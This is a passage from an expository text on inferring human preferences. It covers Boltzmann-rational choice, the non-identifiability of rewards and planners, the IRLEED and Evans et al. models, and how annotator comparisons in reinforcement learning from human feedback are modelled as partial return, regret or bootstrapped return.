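| w = 2 | 15.9% | 12.9% | under 0.1% | 28.8% |
| Any w | 22.2% | 70.1% | 7.8% | 100% |

An observer who only wants to know how much she dislikes traffic can read the last column, which averages over the uncertainty about β.

Her first turn alone could not distinguish w = 1 with β = 0.4 from w = 2 with β = 0.1. The gap between the routes is 2 points if w = 1 and 8 points if w = 2, but β times the gap is 0.8 in both cases, so both hypotheses predict the same choices. The fork distinguishes them because the gap there is 5 points under either hypothesis. Her seven good choices and one bad one at the fork are 3.6 times as probable with β = 0.4 as with β = 0.1.

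Grids become unworkable as the unknowns multiply. With ten reward weights and β, and ten values for each, there are 100 billion combinations. Observers then usually draw samples from the posterior instead, with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start from any reward function and any β.
2. Propose a small random change to them.
3. Solve the planning problem for the new reward function, and multiply the prior by the likelihood to get a score.
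4. If the new score is higher than the old one, move to the new combination. If it is lower, move with probability (new score)/(old score), and otherwise stay put and count the old combination again.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of the time spent on each combination approximates its posterior probability.

For the commuter, a proposed move from w = 1 to w = 2 at β = 0.4 is accepted 23% of the time (12.9/57.2), and the move back is always accepted.

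Bajgar and colleagues point out that large random changes usually fail at step 4, while small ones produce samples that barely differ from one another. Their own sampler uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant but plausible combinations. Because it starts from Q-values, one subtraction replaces the planning in step 3:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the best action in the next state

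They hold β fixed. Adding it as another unknown is easy in principle but makes sampling harder, because combinations with the same product of β and the gap fit equally well. These combinations form a long, narrow ridge that random changes tend to miss.

### Strong preferences or careful choices

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. Tea may be worth 1 point more to them and their rationality level may be β = 2, or tea may be worth 2 points more and β = 1. Both give 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The data can therefore identify only the product of β and the rewards, and the observer needs a prior to separate them. If the prior makes the second explanation three times as probable as the first, it will still be three times as probable however many of these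 choices the observer sees.

This ambiguity matters for judging how rational a person is. If another person chooses tea only 73% of the time, they may be more careless or may have a weaker preference for tea. We can still predict more choices of the same kind, and we can work out which drink the person prefers as long as β is positive.

| What breaks the tie | How it helps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
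| A fixed reward scale | Something familiar, such as a minute of walking, gets a set value, and the observer measures β against it | It matters to the person, and equally in every situation |
| Several people with one goal | The gap is the same for everyone, so differences in consistency come from β | They want the same thing, equally strongly |
| A calibration task | The observer measures β where the rewards are known | β is the same in the new task |

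The commuter's example used a fixed scale. If she enjoys walking on warm evenings, some of her deliberate choices will look careless. Comparing people who share a goal gives only the ratio between their rationality levels. If one finds the better exit 88% of the time and the other 73%, the first has twice the β of the second, but the values could be 2 and 1 or 20 and 10. A calibrated β may not carry over to another task, because people's decision noise correlates only weakly between tasks.

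Even recent theoretical guarantees depend on such assumptions. For people who are still learning what they like, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer's average error shrinks over time, but the observer has to know β and the sum of the rewards over all the options. The method chooses rewards that reproduce the observed frequencies, so the difference in reward between two options is (1/β) times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If someone chooses tea 80 times and coffee 20 times, the difference is 1.39 points if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. The observer needs to know the sum because adding a constant to every reward would not change the choices.

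The same work shows why mistakes are useful to an observer. It assumes only that the learner's average loss per choice falls to zero. An observer can find the best option by copying the learner's latest action, with a total loss at most one point higher than the learner's. But no method can guarantee that the observer's error about the sizes of the rewards will shrink, because a learner who almost always takes the best option reveals little about how much worse the others are.

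Systematic errors can also reveal what a person wants, if the observer knows the bias. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of what the two nearby rewards are worth, so their path doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does show their preference. An observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would draw the wrong conclusion from the same path.

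### Impatience or lack of interest

Biases add further ambiguity. Suppose someone always takes 3 points now over a reward three steps later that the observer believes is worth 10. They may be impatient, perhaps to their own detriment. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth only 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 now. Or they may have a discount factor of 0.9 and value the later reward at less than about 4.1, which makes it worth less than 3 now, since 4.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 3. They would then be acting sensibly, and the observer would be wrong about what they like.

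A noise model narrows this down a little. If a patient person valued the later reward at 4, it would be worth 2.92 to them now, almost as much as the 3 points. With β = 1, they would take the 3 points only 52% of the time, and the probability of doing so ten times in a row would be about 0.15%. If they valued the later reward at 1.71 instead, it would be worth 1.25 to them now, exactly what it is worth to the impatient person. Both people would then take the 3 points 85% of the time, so we could never tell them apart by watching them repeat the choice.

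A different choice could distinguish an impatient person from one who is uninterested in the reward. If the observer offers 5 points now or the reward now, discounting doesn't affect the choice, so the impatient person will usually take the reward and the uninterested one will usually take the 5 points. Once the observer knows what the reward is worth to the person, they can use choices with various delays to infer how steeply the person discounts. This only works if the person's tastes and discounting are the same in all the choices.

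### Temptation, false beliefs and noise

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred a person's preferences and biases together. Their model had five unknowns: how much each option is worth to the person; what the person believes about the world; how strongly they discount future rewards; whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they foresee their own temptation; and how noisy their choices are. They gave each unknown a uniform prior and computed the joint posterior on a grid.

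Their test case was a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off towards the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Her behaviour is inefficient whichever she wanted, because she didn't reach the café and the other donut shop was nearer to where she started. Her choice makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and is naive, like the gym member who goes home. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated person would.

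The naive explanation fits only a narrow range of preferences. In a simplified version with one donut shop, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), and donuts have a full value of 5. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, so she values the donuts at 5/4 = 1.25 and the café at a sixth of its full value. She heads for the café only if its full value is more than 7.5. When the donut shop is one step away and the café three, she values the donuts at 2.5 and the café at a quarter of its full value. She gives in only if the café's full value is less than 10.

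Evans and colleagues found the same pattern with their model. They inferred that either Alice's choices were very noisy or she was naive, and that if she was naive, she valued the café slightly more than the donuts. Allowing for false beliefs added further explanations. When the noodle shop was closed and Beth might not have known, she might have been heading there and settled for the café. How much she likes noodles and whether she thinks the shop is open were then linked in the model, because the first affects her route only if she thinks the shop is open.

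In the clearest test, one person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, because it could explain the visits to the donut shop as giving in to temptation and the café visit as avoiding it. When the model did not allow for time inconsistency, it inferred that the person preferred donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The 59% figure rose as Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, so the conclusion depended partly on that prior.

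They also asked people to judge the same walks. Among 120 people who had already seen the walker go efficiently to the café twice, the highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding it for Beth's. Another 71 people, who had seen no earlier walks, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation explains a walk only under a narrow range of preferences, so its prior probability is spread over many cases that don't fit, which lowers its probability under Bayes' rule.

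After seeing the three visits, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but also to an even split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, but a 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. Even close agreement with human judges would not show that the inference was right, because there was no real walker whose preferences anyone could check. Evans and colleagues also call for a better standard than human judgement.

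### Several people with one goal

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use differences between people to separate a shared goal from individual failings. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator a precision, which is that person's β, and an accuracy, which depends on a personal error ε in how they see the rewards:

reward as person i sees it = shared reward + εᵢ

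Each person then follows the Boltzmann rule with their own β, applied to soft Q-values for the rewards as they see them. A low β makes a person's choices erratic, whereas someone with a large ε may be perfectly consistent while pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

IRLEED fits the model by comparing how often each person visits each place with how often the current estimates predict they would. It adjusts each person's ε to shrink the gap for that person. It adjusts the shared reward using everyone's gaps, weighted by β so that more precise people count more. It raises a person's β if they earn more reward than predicted, according to the rewards as that person sees them, and lowers it if they earn less.

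Assuming a shared goal leaves some ambiguity, because each person's behaviour depends only on β × (shared reward + ε), where β is their precision and ε is their personal error. With ten features and five people, the data can determine at most 50 numbers, but the model has 65: ten for the shared reward, fifty for the errors and five for the precisions. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward is among the best fits, but not that it is the only one. They also warn that the basic method could set the shared reward to zero and explain everything with personal errors. Their practical version penalises large errors, which in effect assumes that people's errors are small and don't all point the same way. If every demonstrator overrates the same shortcut, the method will treat that preference as part of the goal.

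A grid-world test of IRLEED used five simulated demonstrators at each of 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, with 40 trajectories per demonstrator. Policies learned with IRLEED did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the demonstrations as one expert's. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but inaccurate. The test favoured IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators followed IRLEED's own model of behaviour.

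The other tests compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the method it extends. In two simulated control tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani measured each policy's return relative to the best demonstrator's. With imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.55 at balancing a pole and 1.28 at landing a spacecraft, while IQ scored 0.97 and 0.68. With precise and accurate demonstrators, the two methods did equally well at balancing the pole. For a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED learned more than IQ from a mixture of one good, one mediocre and one poor trajectory, but less than it learned from the good one alone.

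Only one test used recordings of people. Adding human games to those of a trained program raised IRLEED's scores from 768 to 910 on *Space Invaders* and from 8,049 to 9,336 on *Q\*bert*, while IQ's scores barely changed. The human recordings came from web browsers and had different colours and frame rates from the simulator, so some of what IRLEED filtered out may have been these differences rather than poor play. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only in the grid world, so the other results show that weighting demonstrators helps a program perform well, but not that IRLEED estimates their expertise correctly.

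### Any goal fits any behaviour

All these methods assume limits on how a person can be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They supposed that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot help. The observer's remaining task is to split the policy π into a reward function R and a planner p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

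They proved that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. A planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives is enough to show this. The commuter's policy is therefore compatible with a love of traffic or a hatred of walking, as long as her planner ignores the reward function.

Not knowing the person's planner creates a worse ambiguity than the others in inverse reinforcement learning. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change which options a person prefers, and watching an optimal person in many different environments can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity. An unknown planner can make the inferred goal wrong in every respect, and observing new environments may not help, because the policy already specifies what the person does in them.

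In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

It has no value until the observer supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. The person's behaviour is a fact, but what would be good for them depends on R.

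They also describe how badly a helper could do by acting on the wrong goal. Regret is the best policy's return minus the chosen policy's return. Using a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the helper follows, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. For any policy, the regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. For example, suppose a helper can bring about three outcomes, which are worth 1, 0 and −1 to the person under R, and −1, 0 and 1 under −R. The worst possible regret is 2. Choosing either extreme outcome risks a regret of 2, and choosing the middle one guarantees a regret of 1.

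The ambiguity matters in practice when the observer can influence the person. Suppose someone buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may have come to want the product and bought it rationally, or the advertisement may have impaired their judgement without changing what they wanted. Both explanations fit their behaviour with and without the advertisement. A seller who assumes that customers are rational will conclude that manipulating them gave them what they wanted.

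### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores all rewards looks contrived, so a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a planner-reward pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any given policy and are simple to build from it.

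| Pair | What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, because every reward is zero | Follows π whatever the rewards are |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 point for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 point for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

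If the commuter forgets her umbrella, the pair (p_g, R_π) implies that she wanted to forget it, and (p_π, 0) implies that she didn't care. She can't make a mistake under either pair, while under (−p_g, −R_π) everything she does is a mistake.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject the three degenerate pairs. A program for any compatible pair can produce the policy with one more instruction, applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be written as the policy plus a few instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

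The other step is to argue that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about a person's aims and biases, is well above the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable pair has to specify exactly how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so picking one set of judgements takes information that isn't in the policy. People have also looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

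These arguments are weaker than the theorem. They show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but such a pair could still be part of the shortest description of the policy. The shortest program that reproduces a chess computer's moves may be its own code, with a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions. If people's behaviour comes from goals and planning in a similar way, the shortest program for it might contain a reasonable pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. But nobody knows whether the brain separates goals from planning in this way. Even if such a program existed, someone would still have to decide which part of it was the goal.

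This objection doesn't apply to the reversed pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards before using them, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. If the commuter dislikes traffic and is fairly good at avoiding it, her behaviour fits equally well with loving traffic and being fairly bad at finding it. In the Boltzmann model, this corresponds to changing the signs of both β and the rewards. The two pairs differ by a couple of minus signs, so even if the shortest program contains a reasonable pair, simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

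Complexity also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every degenerate pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and restrict their result to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short. The restriction seems fair, because a language that made the right answer short would already contain the judgement the observer hoped to infer.

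Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't make simplicity sufficient to identify the right pair either. The pair (p_π, 0) takes about as long to run as the policy. The pair (p_g, R_π) would take longer if the planner ran the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy just once.

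### Assumptions beyond behaviour

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from behaviour alone. One example is assuming full rationality. Another is fixing the form of the planner, as Evans and colleagues did.

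Examining how a person makes decisions internally might provide some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Her decision procedure would show which goal she has, because it would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was low. But interpreting the procedure requires knowing what its parts represent, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

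A later note by Armstrong, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, gives an example of a simple assumption of this kind. A short program scans an agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to histories and a part that chooses actions using those numbers. If it can verify that the agent acts this way, it outputs the first part as the reward function, which may be far more complex than the program itself. The program would find no such parts in a human brain and would output a trivial reward. Inferring people's rewards would require a different rule, with assumptions about how human minds work.

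Economists have a similar problem when a person's choices contradict each other. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on how to infer what is good for such a person, and argues that theorists should state the values behind their method. It proposes "consumer autonomy", a weaker form of the principle that consumers are the best judges of their own interests, which is meant to allow for their errors. The argument doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem directly, but it supports their conclusion that choosing a method involves a value judgement.

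### Learning the biases from data

If observers have to assume something, they might assume very little and learn the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An observer who wrongly assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

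Shah and colleagues trained a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the reversed pair, so they tried two methods, each with a further assumption. In one, the observer knows the rewards in 7,000 tasks, learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The observer first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

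They tested both on 14×14 grids with twelve simulated people. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident or underconfident, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earns using the inferred reward function.

| Method | All twelve people | Optimal person | Person with Boltzmann noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
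| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann person | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

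Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong model. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network, because the exact planner scored 98.1 for the optimal person. Their full results suggest a more favourable view of learning, since the exact planner's average was well below that of either learned planner. In these tasks, ignoring noise did far more damage than ignoring bias. The exact planner scored between 87 and 99 for people who were biased but not noisy, even though it did not model their biases, but it failed with most of the noisy people.

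The method that learned everything from scratch shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It was the best at predicting the optimal person's actions on new maps, getting 72% right compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Its score was the same for all twelve people, which suggests that its planner had learned to ignore the rewards, much like the planner in (p_π, 0). An observer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

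Starting from a rational planner was enough to avoid this, so a fairly weak assumption can help a lot. It may help less with real people, who probably have different biases in different tasks. Shah and colleagues also had 8,000 complete policies for each simulated person, each specifying what that person would do on every square of a map, far more than anyone could collect from a real person.

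## What a comparison of two trajectories says about optimality

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons by showing contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. Each clip showed a segment, which is a stretch of a trajectory that may start and stop anywhere. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

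The usual model of these answers is the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the annotator gives each segment a score S:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(β S₁) / [exp(β S₁) + exp(β S₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (S₁ − S₂)))

This is Boltzmann choice between two options. The rule does not specify what the score measures, so the observer has to decide that before using a preference to infer whether the behaviour was optimal.

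### Three possible scores

The annotator might compare the reward collected in each segment (partial return), how far each segment fell short of the best possible (regret), or the reward collected plus the future reward they expect from the final state (bootstrapped return):

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(final state)

The sums run over the steps of the segment. Q\* is the Q-value and V\*(s) is the highest Q-value available in state s, while V is the annotator's own estimate, which may be wrong. Low regret is good, so the score S is minus the regret, which some researchers call the cumulative advantage. When actions have predictable results, the intermediate terms cancel:

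regret = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(final state)]

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a task in which the actor loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment the actor takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The table adds a third segment, which starts much further from the goal, and assumes that the annotator's estimates are correct.

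| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, from 5 steps away | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Two steps away from the goal, from 5 steps away | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| Two steps towards the goal, from 20 steps away | −2 | 0 | −20 |

An annotator who compares partial returns is indifferent between all three. One who compares regret or bootstrapped return prefers the step towards the goal in the first two, with a probability of 98% at β = 1. Between the last two, an annotator who compares regret prefers the actor who is far from the goal but heading the right way, while one who compares bootstrapped return prefers the actor who started close to the goal but is walking the wrong way.

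Luck can also make the two scores differ. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a one in 1,000 chance of paying 100, so buying it loses 0.9 points on average. Someone who buys a ticket and wins has a partial return of 99 and a regret of 0.9. Someone who doesn't buy one has 0 for both. An annotator who compares returns will almost certainly prefer the winner, but one who compares regret has a 71% chance of preferring the person who didn't buy a ticket.

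### A careful annotator who looks worse than random

Suppose two segments both end the task. Segment A earns 5 of a possible 10 points, and segment B earns 3 of a possible 3. With β = 1, an annotator who compares returns prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. The regrets are 5 and 0, so an annotator who compares regret prefers B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5)), or 0.993.

If an observer knows the rewards but wrongly assumes that the second annotator compares returns, the annotator will seem to pick the worse segment 99.3% of the time. The β that best fits these answers is −2.5, which describes someone who seeks out bad outcomes, although the annotator is careful and has a β of 1. The opposite mistake also produces a negative estimate. If the observer assumes regret and the annotator compares returns, the best fit is −0.4.

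Bootstrapped return doesn't help with this pair. Nothing follows either segment, so the scores are still 5 and 3.

In a real dataset the error would be harder to notice. If only a quarter of the comparisons were like A and B, and both scores favoured the same segment by 2 points in the rest, the annotator who compares regret would choose the segment with the higher return 66% of the time. The observer would then estimate a β of 0.34, which looks like the value for an ordinary, rather careless person.

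Knox and colleagues point out that return and regret agree when both segments start in the same state, end the task and involve no randomness. An observer could therefore measure β on such pairs, then use pairs like A and B to find out which score the annotator uses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a similar precaution by having simulated annotators compare whole trajectories rather than segments.

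Even when the annotator compares regret, a preference is only a relative judgement. Suppose each segment is equally likely to be optimal or to have a regret of 2, independently of the other. With β = 1, a preference raises the chance that the preferred segment is optimal from 50% to 69%. A perfectly reliable annotator could raise it only to 75%, because a quarter of the time both segments are suboptimal and one of them is still preferred. A right-or-wrong label from that perfectly reliable annotator would show whether the segment is optimal. If the annotator compares returns, a preference may give no information about optimality, as when A is preferred to B despite earning only half the return available to it.

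### Which score fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

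They measured how well each model predicted the answers by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so they gave a typical answer probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

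A separate analysis is more convincing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position, with a correlation of about 0.3. This shows that people considered more than the reward in each segment, but not that they compared regret. The analysis combined the values of the first and final states into a single number, so it can't show whether people made allowances for an easy start, as they would if they compared regret rather than bootstrapped return. The grid also had no randomness, so the study can't show whether people would give credit for a good decision that turned out badly.

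The researchers also learned reward functions from these preferences. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model, and it did worse than random driving without them.

Knox and colleagues also object to partial return on theoretical grounds. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. An annotator who compares returns without error ranks winning first, the certain 0 second and losing last, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so we can't tell from their answers which action is optimal. An annotator who compares regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even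 after seeing it lose, and rejects it when the prize is 9.

Tasks that can end early cause another problem. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher return, but it can change the best policy. If a reward of −1 per step becomes +1, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, preferences based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while those based on partial return sometimes don't.

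The main objection to regret is that the proof assumes an annotator who can recognise optimal behaviour, which is a strong requirement. A chess novice can see that a player has lost a queen, but probably not that the sacrifice was the best move. Computing regret also requires planning under every candidate reward function, so the researchers had to approximate it.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

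Most systems that learn from comparisons assume partial return, and many work well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain how these systems could work well even if people compare regret. Both models add up one number per step for each trajectory and put the difference between the two totals through the same formula. If people compare regret, those numbers are advantages, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), but an observer who assumes partial return mistakes them for rewards.

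For the commuter at the railway station, turning into the park has an advantage of 0 and taking the main road has an advantage of −2. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. If a program treats advantages as rewards, the most it can collect from any state is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. It therefore makes the same choices as it would under her true reward function.

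Small errors can spoil this. If the program learns a value of 0.1 instead of 0 for an action that leads back to where it started, it may keep repeating that action, collecting 0.1 each time, and never get home. How much harm this does depends on how much reward the loop appears to offer.

The mistake is also more serious for an observer who wants to know what the commuter values. The −2 for the main road comes from comparing it with the park. If the council closes the park, the main road may be the best route left, but the observer will still think she dislikes it by 2 points and won't know that traffic is the reason.

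The choice between return and regret matters less for a single answer from a language model. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, as Liu and colleagues note. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting point, so return and regret give the same preference if nothing follows the answers. The difference matters again in conversations with several turns, and when annotators judge unfinished work.

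### Separating goals from beliefs

Interpreting preferences as regret comparisons can also go wrong when the annotator misunderstands the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach some treasure quickly. The annotator prefers a segment in which the robot moves left, because they believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. In fact, a wall blocks the way. An observer who knows about the wall and assumes that the annotator does too can explain the preference only by a large reward for moving left, and so mistakes the annotator's false belief for part of their goal.

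With bootstrapped return, the observer can attribute the preference to V, the annotator's expectations about the left edge, and leave the reward function alone. Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which this works:

1. The annotator's preferences between endless futures, including uncertain ones, follow the expected total of some reward function.
2. The annotator prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They use the same picture of the world and of the actor's later behaviour for every segment, and in this picture the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs.

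By the theorem, some pair of functions r and V then reproduces all of the annotator's preferences between segments, and in any such pair, r ranks endless futures as the annotator does. The picture in the second condition doesn't have to be accurate.

The data can separate r from V because two segments that end in the same state have the same V. V cancels, so a preference between them depends only on the rewards along the way. The proof measures rewards relative to the long-run average that the annotator expects. This average depends on the annotator's beliefs, but it is the same constant in every state, so subtracting it doesn't change which endless future is better.

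Marklund and Van Roy tried the method on a 5×5 grid with two simulated annotators. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the annotators' expectations varied more between states, and faster when both segments ended in the same place.

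They also worked out, for each combination of true and assumed score, whether an observer who knows how the environment works would infer the right goals from unlimited data.

| What the annotator compares | Observer assumes partial return | Observer assumes regret | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
| Regret | only if the annotator's beliefs are correct | only if the annotator's beliefs are correct | only if the annotator's beliefs are correct |
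| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, partly because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. But "yes" means only that the observer recovers the goals. An annotator who compares regret can still look irrational to an observer who already knows the rewards, as segments A and B showed. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the first state to account for an easy or difficult start. Their model also assumes that annotators see everything that happened, and they tested it only on simulated annotators, so it is unclear how well it describes people.

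Even a slight confusion of beliefs with goals can lead to very poor results. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which this happens because a reward function gives a little weight to a means as well as to the end it serves. In chess, a program that learned to value capturing the queen for its own sake might capture it when it should deliver checkmate.

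### What the annotator expects of the actor

An annotator also has to guess how well the actor will behave after the segment ends. Regret assumes that the annotator imagines perfect play. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. Their model replaces the advantage under perfect play with the advantage under the policy that the annotator expects the car to have after training:

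score = Σ γᵗ [Q^belief(sₜ, aₜ) − V^belief(sₜ)]

An annotator may therefore prefer the inland road while knowing that the cliff road is optimal. An observer who assumed that the annotator's preferences were based on regret would interpret this one as a mistake or a dislike of cliffs.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. They showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car was faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

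People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Those who saw the crash described the car as less capable, which supports the explanation based on beliefs, but a crash might also make people care more about safety, which would change what they want rather than what they expect.

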